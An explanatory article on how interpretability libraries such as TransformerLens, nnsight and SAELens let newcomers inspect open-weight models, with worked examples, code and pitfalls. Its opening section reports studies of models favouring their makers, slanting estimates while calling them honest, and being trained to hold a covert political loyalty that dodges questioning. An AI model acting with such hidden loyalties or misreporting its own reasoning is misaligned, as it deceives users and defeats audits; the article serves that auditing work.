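# Open-source interpretability libraries and how far they lower the skill barrier

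## What does inspecting a model's internals involve, step by step?

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the computations inside a neural network in order to explain, predict or change its behaviour. Open-source interpretability libraries are free programs for this work. They run on models with open weights, meaning models whose parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. How far do these libraries enable someone who can follow a Python tutorial, but has done no interpretability research, to audit a model for hidden or unintended behaviour?

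Someone who has downloaded an assistant model and uses it daily might reasonably come to suspect that it favours a company or a government. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and AI judges scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI went easier on their own maker than on the others, while models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. On a scale where 1 would mean a model that always excuses its maker and always condemns everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15 and OpenAI's 0.04. Nobody would notice this bias in ordinary use, and detecting it took a large statistical test.

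NIST, the US standards institute, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models did. CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, found the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a user who questioned it only in English could see little of the censorship. A distilled model, which is trained to imitate another, can also answer differently from the original. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that one open DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence shows they existed.

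Inspection can start with asking the assistant, but *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust the reply. In one test, a user wants an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and adds that a good cause will receive money if the figure stays below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised the figure down to 36 million, and the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower chance of the AI bubble popping when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. The biases were often small and varied between models. Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause, and GPT models showed no tilt towards OpenAI on the investment question. But a user cannot tell in advance which sort of model is answering. In *Narrow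 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to serve one politician covertly. Questioning exposed them only when the questioner already knew whom to suspect, and seldom even then.

Measuring a model's tilt, even accurately, doesn't show what caused it. Finke and Casper list three possible causes: a deliberate choice by the company, a side effect of its data or instructions, or a goal that the model formed in training without anyone intending it. Their experiment cannot distinguish between them. A pro-government answer may come from routine data collection. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%, which suggests that their makers had collected this material with the rest of the training data.

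A user with access to a model's weights can stop the computation at any point, copy out the numbers, overwrite some, and let the run continue. None of this relies on the model's description of itself. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers through very different computations, and that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. They consider internal inspection most needed for things such as intentions hidden from the output. They also warn that it takes far more researcher time than testing answers and often yields incomplete explanations.

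### What there is to look at

Nearly all current assistants are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice. First, attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then adds a mix of numbers drawn from them in those proportions. Next, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge, processes each token's vector separately and adds the result.

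Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since every part of the model adds to it, its value after two layers is simply

h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are what the attention heads added and m₁ and m₂ what the MLPs added. This makes the model far easier to study than it might have been, because an investigator can credit each part with its own contribution. Any number that the model computes along the way is an activation. Weights stay the same from one text to the next; activations exist only for a text that somebody has run.

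After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Real residual vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses four. The model has a single layer, and the prompt asks whether a certain company treats its customers well. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) stands for "praise of this company". Multiplying a vector by this direction entry by entry and adding up the results measures how strongly the vector points that way.

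| Point in the computation | Residual vector at the last token | Strength of "praise" |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.4) | 0.04 |
| After attention adds (0.5, 0.0, 0.3, 0.0) | (0.7, −0.1, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.34 |
| After the MLP adds (0.1, 0.9, 0.0, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.0) | 1.12 |

The MLP supplied 0.78 of the final 1.12, so an investigator would look there first. If the stored vector for "Yes" is (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and the one for "No" is (0, 0.5, 1, 0), their logits are 1.2 and 0.7, and if these are the only tokens available, the model writes "Yes" with a probability of 62%. Subtracting the praise (1.12 times its direction) from the final vector lowers that probability to 46%. The numbers are invented and real models also rescale the vector, but measuring a direction and then removing it is a large part of what interpretability researchers do.

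A direction that stands for something, as this one does, is called a feature. Single neurons (the individual units inside an MLP) often cannot serve this purpose because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have entries by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Some concepts, however, do not seem to lie along straight directions at all. A model may also represent the same concept in several places, so removing a direction that changes its behaviour need not remove the concept.

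### Eight steps of an audit

The four-number example gave us the direction, but in a real model someone has to find it, work out what it stands for and check that interpretation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into three stages: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do and how they interact, and test the descriptions, going back if a test fails. Someone who starts with a downloaded model and a suspicion about it also has work to do before and after these stages. The whole process has eight steps, and steps 3 to 6 cover the three stages in more detail.

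1. Load the model and make its internals readable. The download is a set of files full of numbers, and a library such as TransformerLens or nnsight gives the auditor a way to refer to each place inside the running network.
2. Record and change activations. The auditor runs a prompt about the suspected company, saves the residual stream at some layer, and can overwrite it with other values in a second run.
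3. Split the activations into features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
4. Read what a feature stands for. The dictionary comes without names, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strong and writes a description.
5. Trace which features led to an output. Most current methods do this for one token at a time, Barez and colleagues note, whereas favouritism tends to spread over a whole answer.
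6. Test the explanation by intervention. If the "praise" feature is behind the kind words, weakening it should make them less kind, and weakening an unrelated feature should not.
7. Decide where to look and form a hypothesis. Which company or government, in which language, on what sort of question, at which layer?
8. Reach a verdict, which may be "nothing found".

The steps do not strictly follow the numbered order. Choosing where to look is listed seventh, but an auditor first does it when picking the first prompt and does it again after every surprising result. A bad choice can undermine all the other steps. Someone who examines Kimi K2 Thinking only with English prompts will save activations from runs in which the censorship hardly operates, and every later step may then run without problems and find nothing. Finding nothing is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may not have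 the behaviour, the prompts may have missed it, or the dictionary may have no feature for it.

### Programming, computing power and judgement

People inspected networks long before shared libraries existed. Barez and colleagues describe the early work of the deep-learning era as largely manual, with researchers examining neurons one by one and reporting what they saw. In the mid-2010s, researchers found single neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can yield millions of features, too many to examine by hand.

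An outsider faces three separate barriers to this work, and a tool that lowers one may not lower the others. The most visible is programming. Model families are built differently (Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, use different variants of both attention and MLP), so code that picks out activations in one may fail on another.

Getting enough computing power is mostly a matter of money. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, though saved activations also need room. The strongest open models need more. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release that June and ran it on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 data-centre chips. Even on that hardware, CAISI used a compressed version that stores the model's numbers in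 8 bits instead of 16.

Judgement is the hardest barrier to define. Auditors need it to decide what a feature represents, where to look next and when to stop. They can learn some of it from a manual. The rest is tacit expertise, which people develop through practice and working with others, and which instructions do not fully convey. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, traces the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that we can know more than we can tell. For example, most of us can recognise a familiar face among thousands but could not explain how.

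Harry Collins, a sociologist, had by then been studying this among scientists for about thirty years. The best-known case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that got a laser working had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with people who already had a working one. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser failed.

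Rivalry was part of the trouble, as laboratories answered questions but volunteered little. But openness would not have been enough, because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. Collins gives the example of a wire in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. Builders also thought some details mattered when they did not. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the exact curve it thought necessary, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

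The parallel with copying a laser is weak for steps 1 and 2, because an open-source library arrives complete and should run the same way on the next person's machine. It is much closer for the later steps, and in one respect an auditor is worse off than the laser builders, who knew they had succeeded when the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins went on to study early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell whether a detector worked, since physicists were still arguing about that. An auditor inspecting a downloaded assistant has the same problem, because the code can run without an error and produce a feature, a label and a tidy diagram even when the explanation is wrong.

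## How do TransformerLens and nnsight let someone read and change a model's internals?

Loading a model and accessing its activations, the first two steps of an audit, are close to ordinary programming. Most people start with Transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face that provides working code for nearly every open model family. It runs on PyTorch, a general toolkit for neural networks. Transformers is mainly for running models. A user enters a prompt and gets back logits or text, and by default the library keeps the activations computed in between only until the computation no longer needs them.

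PyTorch represents a network as nested modules (a layer is a module, and so is the MLP inside it), and a programmer can attach a function, called a hook, to any of them. Each time that module runs, PyTorch passes its output to the hook. The hook can copy the output or return different values for the rest of the model to use.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that edits Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as it processes the prompt "The truth is the". A hook sets three neurons in the layer 16 MLP to 10 at the last token, and the model then writes "lie" instead of "truth". In plain PyTorch, this edit takes six lines, including one that removes the hook afterwards. If someone forgets that line, the edit stays in place and alters the model for every later prompt.

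TransformerLens, created by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, spares its users most of this. It loads a model with hook points already in place, each with a fixed name. The command `run_with_cache` runs a prompt and returns the logits and an activation cache, which is a dictionary of the activations recorded during the run. The entry `blocks.0.hook_in` holds the residual stream as it enters the first layer, which is numbered 0, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the weights that each attention head in that layer gave to earlier tokens. Another command, `run_with_hooks`, accepts functions written by the user that can change activations during the run.

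With these two commands, someone who suspects an assistant of favouring a company can ask it about that company and about a competitor, save both caches and compare the same entry in each. They can then copy an entry from one run into the other, which is called activation patching, to test whether that entry causes the difference in the answers.

### The logit lens

A good first experiment is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020. The stored vectors that a model uses to score each token at the end form a table called the unembedding matrix, and nothing prevents an investigator from applying it halfway through the model:

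logits after layer ℓ = W · norm(hℓ)

Here hℓ is the residual vector after layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the unembedding matrix. The token with the highest logit is the model's leading prediction at that depth. The lens works because every layer adds to the same vector, so an intermediate vector often encodes information in roughly the same way as the final one. In early layers it often does not, and the lens returns words with no evident connection to the prompt.

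The four-number model from the worked example, which answers whether a company treats its customers well, shows how to read the result. It stores the vectors (1, 0.5, 0, 0) for "Yes" and (0, 0.5, 1, 0) for "No", and has no rescaling step.

| Point in the computation | Logit for "Yes" | Logit for "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0.15 | −0.05 | 55% |
| After attention | 0.65 | 0.25 | 60% |
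| After the MLP | 1.20 | 0.70 | 62% |

The MLP contributed 0.78 of the final 1.12 of "praise", but it raised the probability of "Yes" by only two percentage points because most of its output pushes "Yes" and "No" up equally. The lens detects a change only if it alters which word comes next. If an assistant's middle layers carried a strong favourable signal about its maker for use three sentences later, the lens might barely register it.

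The experiment takes a few lines of code on a real model. This version uses nnsight (also written NNsight), the other main library, and GPT-2, a small twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

lm = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with lm.trace("Most customers of this company are"):
    middle = lm.transformer.h[5].output
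    scores = lm.lm_head(lm.transformer.ln_f(middle))
    best = scores[0, -1].argmax().save()

print(lm.tokenizer.decode(best))
```

The line that begins `middle` reads the residual stream after the sixth layer. The next line applies the final rescaling (`ln_f`) and the unembedding matrix (`lm_head`), and the third picks the token with the highest score at the end of the prompt. An example on NNsight's project page runs the same calculation after the last layer, on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's city, and returns " Paris".

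*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes an add-on to nnsight that shortens this further, with a single function that applies the lens to every layer and returns the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Someone who can follow a Python tutorial can run the function in an afternoon.

Choosing which token to look at is harder. An assistant's reply to a question about a company may well open with "The" or "I", and a lens on that first position would then mainly show how the model starts a sentence. A vocabulary also typically has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and it may split a rarer word into parts. An auditor who follows just one of these tokens can miss much of the probability. nnterp has a helper that, given "London", also counts tokens such as "Lon".

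### TransformerLens before and after version 3.0

For its first years, TransformerLens ran its own transformer implementation instead of Hugging Face's code, and its developers had to fit every model family into that one design. This let an experiment written for one model work on all the others. But each new family required more code, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the project's biggest pain point. When version 2.0 came out, the library covered roughly two dozen families, and requests for others kept piling up.

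A rewritten model can also differ from the original. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer listed matching the library's logits to Hugging Face's as one of two main problems with adding models, and planned a tool to compare them. According to the release note for version 2.2.0, reproduced on Safety CLI's page of software updates, the update "greatly improves model accuracy across the board" and everyone should install it. People on earlier versions had therefore been studying less faithful copies, with little reason to notice, since a slightly wrong copy still produces fluent text.

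Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, reverses the arrangement. The new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps Hugging Face's own code and wraps it in an adapter that describes where a model family keeps its embedding, attention, MLP and normalisation modules. The library then adds the usual hook points. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, so 48 adapters covered about 9,000 models. An assistant fine-tuned from a Llama or Qwen model will probably load without extra work.

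Nobody has checked all 9,000 models in depth. During the test phase, Meyer described "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000 models in a post on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects. A test suite now compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face original, and the project publishes a table of the models that have passed end to end. That table is a good starting point for anyone planning an audit. Larson describes support for Mamba models, which are not transformers, as a rough proof of concept.

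### Why an old tutorial can give different numbers

The redesigned loader also leaves a model's weights as Hugging Face supplies them, whereas the old one rewrote them by default. The rewriting changed the model's internal values but not its predictions.

One of these changes, folding, concerns LayerNorm, the rescaling step that GPT-2 applies before each attention and MLP block. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's average, divides by its spread, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. If x is the vector after the division, g the multipliers, b the additions and M the matrix that comes next, the model computes

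M(g·x + b) = (M·g)x + Mb

The old loader computed M·g and Mb in advance and stored them in place of the originals. The next block receives the same result, but an auditor who reads the vector just before M finds x where the original model has g·x + b.

Centring changes the residual stream itself. LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway, so the old loader removed it from everything the layers write. Suppose a LayerNorm follows the final vector of the four-number model, (0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.0). The vector's average is 0.475, so the centred version is (0.325, 0.325, −0.175, −0.475). The "praise" reading falls from 1.12 to 0.46, but LayerNorm produces the same output from both vectors, so the model's answer stays the same. The old loader also centred the unembedding matrix, which subtracts the same amount from every logit. Logits of 1.2 and 0.7 become 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of "Yes"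 stays at 62%.

A tutorial from before April 2026 still gives its original numbers if run unchanged, because version 3 of TransformerLens includes the old loader. If the reader switches to the new loader, as the documentation recommends, and changes nothing else, the old hook names still work and the code runs, but the intermediate numbers are different and no message explains why. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour and gives the fix, a single call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The library's *Model Tables* page warns that the next major version will remove the old loader, after which older tutorials will need changes to work.

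Few people maintain TransformerLens. Meyer, a software engineer, took it over part-time and later worked on the redesign with the help of small donations. The Manifund application was for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a mentee. Nanda suggested the application and funded it, noting that several of Nanda's own projects would benefit. A supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library. Meyer then had to step back, and Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026, two months before the largest release in the project's history. Larson is now building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft new adapters. That could shorten the wait for new models to be supported, though someone still has to confirm that each adapter reads from the right places in the model.

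### nnsight and the intervention graph

nnsight, from a team at Northeastern University, never rewrote the models. It wraps any PyTorch network, including image generators, and lets the user refer to each module by the name it already has. Its central idea is deferred execution. The indented lines under `with lm.trace(...)` do not run as Python reaches them. They describe what should happen once the model runs, and nnsight carries them out at the right moments, then removes its hooks.

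In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' published design, nnsight turns those lines into an intervention graph, a diagram of operations joined by arrows. Arrows called getters bring values out of the model, and arrows called setters put values back. To remove "praise" from the four-number model, a getter would fetch the vector after the MLP, one operation would measure its strength along the praise direction, another would subtract that amount, and a setter would return the result. The graph can't contain loops, so a value from layer 20 can't change layer 10 in the same run. Because the graph contains the whole experiment but not the model, nnsight can save it to a file or send it to another computer.

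In version 0.5 and later, according to NNsight's guide *llms.md*, the user's code now runs as ordinary Python in a separate thread, which pauses at each request until the model reaches that module. Users can therefore print real values partway through the run or write a normal `if` statement, which makes the library easier for a beginner. But they have to request layers in the order the model runs them and call `.save()` on anything they want to keep.

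### Memory, and models too large to run at home

Neither library reduces the memory that a model needs. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 GB, more than a single data-centre card with 80 GB can hold. Saved activations come on top. Caching one residual vector per layer for a text of 1,000 tokens, in a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, requires

80 × 8,192 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 GB

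Attention weights take more memory because every head in every layer has one for each pair of tokens. The table shows the same calculation for four well-known models, at two bytes per number.

| Model | Weights | Residual stream for 1,000 tokens | Attention weights for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 GB | 0.02 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 0.26 GB | 2 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 1.3 GB | 10 GB |
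| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 4.1 GB | 32 GB |

For a conversation ten times as long, the 70-billion-parameter model's residual stream takes 13 GB and its attention weights take about a terabyte. A beginner who caches everything will soon run out of memory. Keeping only the residual vectors at the last token takes 1.3 MB per prompt, so a thousand prompts need about as much space as the full residual stream of the shorter conversation. But the auditor then has to decide beforehand that the interesting activity is at the last token.

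When TransformerLens 3.0 came out, large models were also harder to use because the new loader lacked the old setting for splitting a model across several graphics cards. Larson listed a replacement as work for the following months.

Costs like these may help explain why researchers often study smaller, weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. In 2024, the median new open model was about ten times the size of the median model in the research. Methods that worked in those papers may not work on the assistants people download.

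The nnsight team's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large models loaded on shared computers and runs other people's nnsight experiments on them. The user adds `remote=True` to the code and gets back only the values marked for saving. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching run this way.

| Set-up | Loading the model | Patching run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TransformerLens, own hardware | 20.6 s | 0.33 s |
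| Llama 3.1 8B, nnsight, own hardware | 6.0 s | 0.34 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nnsight through NDIF | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B, nnsight, own hardware | 43.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B, nnsight through NDIF | 0.7 s | 2.4 s |

In the comparison between libraries, "own hardware" meant a machine with four H100 cards, which few private users have. TransformerLens and nnsight patched Llama equally fast, but TransformerLens took nearly three times as long on the smaller GPT2-XL. The team attributed TransformerLens's slow loading to converting the weights, a step that its new loader skips by default, so the loading figure is probably out of date. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the remote service, NDIF, added less than half a second per run and removed the wait for loading. NDIF slows down when it is busy because requests queue. In a test with up to 100 simultaneous users, the typical response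 time rose roughly in line with the number of users.

NDIF was also faster than Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers, when users wanted to change the model's activations. Petals had to send the activations to the user's computer and back, whereas NDIF makes the change on the server. The two were about equally fast when users only wanted the model's output.

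It is less clear whether members of the public can use the service. NDIF's *The Fabric* page restricts the computing resources, which the US National Science Foundation pays for, to people in research or education with an American affiliation or collaborator. But NDIF's getting-started page offers a free key and describes all models as open for public use, so a journalist in Nairobi, for example, can't be sure of getting access. The getting-started page lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and offers to load other models on demand.

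A remote audit examines NDIF's copy of a model, which may be unaltered even if someone tampered with a particular download. To check that download, the user would have to get NDIF to load it or find the hardware to run it.

### Uniform names and a faster engine

nnsight keeps Hugging Face's code, including its module names, which differ between models. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other. nnterp renames the modules so that `layers_output[5]` means the same thing in more than 50 model variants.

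A wrong name at least produces an error, but a change in version 4.54 of Transformers could break code without one. Until then, a layer in a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple, a group of values in Python, with the activations first, and researchers wrote `output[0]` to extract them. From 4.54 on, the layer returned the activations directly, so `output[0]` selected the first prompt in the batch instead. Someone who meant to weaken a feature in eight prompts at once could change only the first and conclude that the feature hardly matters. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments.

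nnterp detected the change on the first day, because it runs a few tests whenever it loads a model. It checks that outputs have the expected shape, that the attention weights a token gives out add up to 1 if the user has asked for them, that an edit affects the output, and that skipping layers does not disturb the order of cause and effect. Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can get past them. Access to attention weights is especially fragile, since it depends on the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, and a new release can change that.

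The newest of these tools is interp-engine, from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside models. Lin (2026) presented it on 31 August in *Introducing: interp-engine* as the software behind the site's own services. It offers 34 standard hook points across all the architectures it supports and builds on vLLM, a program for running models at high speed. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers for large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about seven times the speed in a demonstration. Both comparisons are with plain Transformers, so they don't show how much faster interp-engine is than nnsight, which can also run on vLLM. Beginners may find the sizing tool more useful, since it recommends a graphics card for a given model and list of hook points.

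Neuronpedia checked more than 50 models by comparing interp-engine's outputs with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines. Lin writes in the announcement that it found and helped fix multiple incorrect outputs in the others, but does not name those engines or say how large the errors were. Specialists maintain and use these programs, yet the errors remained until somebody ran the same model through several of them, which a newcomer with only one library installed cannot do.

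### Which mistakes produce an error message?

nnsight does a good deal to help with ordinary mistakes. When a line fails, the message points to that line in the user's own file, although the code actually ran elsewhere. A scanning mode runs the experiment on placeholder data first and catches operations whose dimensions don't fit. These are the mistakes an auditor is likely to make, most of them from NNsight's guide.

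| Mistake | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|
| Asking for layer 100 of a twelve-layer model | An error that points to the line |
| Asking for layer 5 and then layer 1 | An error about the order |
| Giving no prompt | An error: the model did not run |
| Forgetting to save a value | The value is missing after the run |
| Putting code after an open-ended loop over generated tokens | A warning, and that code never runs |
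| Saving a "before" value without copying it, then editing | Nothing: "before" and "after" are identical |
| Using old TransformerLens code with the new loader | Nothing: the numbers differ from the tutorial's |
| Reading the layer next to the intended one | Nothing: the result looks normal |

The software can raise an error when a request is impossible, but not when the request is possible and differs from what the user intended. The "before" and "after" case shows how this could mislead an audit. Suppose the auditor saves the residual vector, sets it to zero and saves it again. Without an explicit copy, both names refer to the same block of memory, which now contains zeros. The comparison shows no difference, so the auditor would naturally conclude that the edit did nothing, although it wiped out the whole layer.

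Someone moving between the libraries can easily read the wrong layer. In TransformerLens, `blocks.6.hook_in` is the residual stream before layer 6, but in nnsight, the output of layer 6 is the stream after it. Both vectors have the same length, so checking their dimensions won't reveal the mistake.

Even careful readers of the nnsight guide can be confused, because it presents a line of code as a correct way to replace a layer's output and later lists the same line as a mistake. The guide also treats the output of a GPT-2 layer as a tuple, while the project's current page, for version 0.8.4 of November 2026, describes it as a plain block of numbers. Someone who follows the older guide with the newer version could repeat the `output[0]` error. AI agents now write much of this code, and both nnsight and interp-engine provide documentation for them, but an agent working from an old guide can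 make the same mistake.

The logit lens offers a quick way to check that an auditor is reading the model correctly. After the last layer it repeats the model's own final calculation, so its logits should match the model's output almost exactly. If they don't, the auditor has probably read the wrong layer, unpacked the output wrongly or left out the rescaling step. The auditor can also make one very large edit, such as setting a whole layer to zero, and confirm that the answer changes. Neither check takes research experience, though a beginner has to know to run them. Both pass whether or not the loader has centred the weights, so two auditors could pass both and still report different values, such as 1.12 and 0.46, when measuring the same "praise" direction in the same model.

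## How does SAELens split activations into features, and what skill does it still take?

The four-number example began with a direction for "praise" that somebody had already found. In a real model, researchers usually find such directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's recorded activations. SAELens is a free Python library for training SAEs and for loading the dictionaries of features that existing ones have learned. It comes from Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia.

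### Rebuilding a vector from a few directions

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f, which gives a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the two b terms are offsets that the SAE learns along with everything else. The function σ switches most features off. In the classic design it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

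loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the total feature strength. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild each vector from thousands of slightly active features, and the individual features might not mean anything.

The final vector in the four-number example was (0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.0). Suppose an SAE has learned six directions for that model, including "praise" (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), "company name" (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) and "question" (0, 0, 1, 0). The other three get readings of zero or less and stay off. Then the vector is exactly

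1.12 × praise + 0.16 × company name + 0.30 × question

With λ = 0.4, this description has no error and a penalty of 0.632. Subtracting 0.2 from every strength removes "company name", raises the error to 0.106 and cuts the penalty to 0.408. This lowers the total from 0.632 to 0.514, so training leads to the less accurate description, in which "praise" has a strength of 0.92 instead of 1.12. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by choosing the active features in other ways.

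| Design | Praise | Company name | Question | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact description | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.106 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.2 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.026 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.116 |

JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any activation below it, leaving the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k strongest features for every token, however simple or complex the text. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of features per token across a training batch, so the number can vary from token to token. Matryoshka SAEs add up losses from nested sets of features. With widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, the SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation vector from the first 4,096 features alone, from the first 8,192, and from all 16,384. This pushes general concepts into the earlier features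 and more specific ones into the later features.

SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka as state of the art and the L1 and TopK designs as legacy, although its first sample run uses L1.

An SAE is small only in comparison with a large model. For GPT-2 small, a typical dictionary maps 768 numbers to 24,576 features. The encoder and decoder each need 768 × 24,576 weights, about 38 million in total, or nearly a third as many as GPT-2 small has. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used a dictionary with 131,072 features for layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, whose vectors have 3,584 entries. That takes about 940 million weights. Dictionaries of this size for all 42 layers would together have more than four times as many weights as the model.

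### Loading a ready-made dictionary

Most auditors don't need to train anything if someone has already published a dictionary for their model. This code loads one from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models.

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

collection = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
dictionary = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"

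model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing(
    "gemma-2-2b", device="cuda")
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(collection, dictionary, device="cuda")

tokens = model.to_tokens("Most customers of this company are")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])
features = cache["blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"]
print(features[0, -1].topk(10))
```

It prints the ten strongest of about 16,000 features at the last token, which someone still has to label.

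The dictionary gives meaningful results only for the kind of activations it was trained on, and the software can check little more than their length. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B takes vectors of 2,304 numbers, so activations of another size cause an error. But Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a dictionary trained on one will run on the other and return a meaningless list of active features. The same happens when the activations come from the wrong layer.

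Weight processing causes a less obvious mismatch. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that most SAEs were trained on raw activations and that TransformerLens's older default loading may break them. Loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing` avoids this. Centring turned the four-number vector into (0.325, 0.325, −0.175, −0.475). With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.2, "praise" is now 0.46 and "question" drops to zero, although the model's answer is unchanged. The new TransformerLens loader doesn't process the weights, but calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` to reproduce an old tutorial's numbers brings the problem back.

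Activations must also be at the right scale, because some trainers rescale them before feeding them to the SAE. If an auditor's activations were half the size of those the SAE was trained on, "question" would read 0.15 and fall below the threshold. A good model card specifies the input the SAE needs. The card for dams2005, in the community release *olmo-3-7b-think-saes*, gives the layer, the input width (4,096) and the number of features (163,840), and says that the activations are raw.

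Each SAE that SAELens loads carries metadata with the model and hook name, which a beginner can compare with their own code. They can then measure the reconstruction error and the average number of active features, known as L0, and check that both are close to the published values. A TopK dictionary keeps the same number of features active for every input (128 in the Olmo one), so only the reconstruction error can show that something is wrong.

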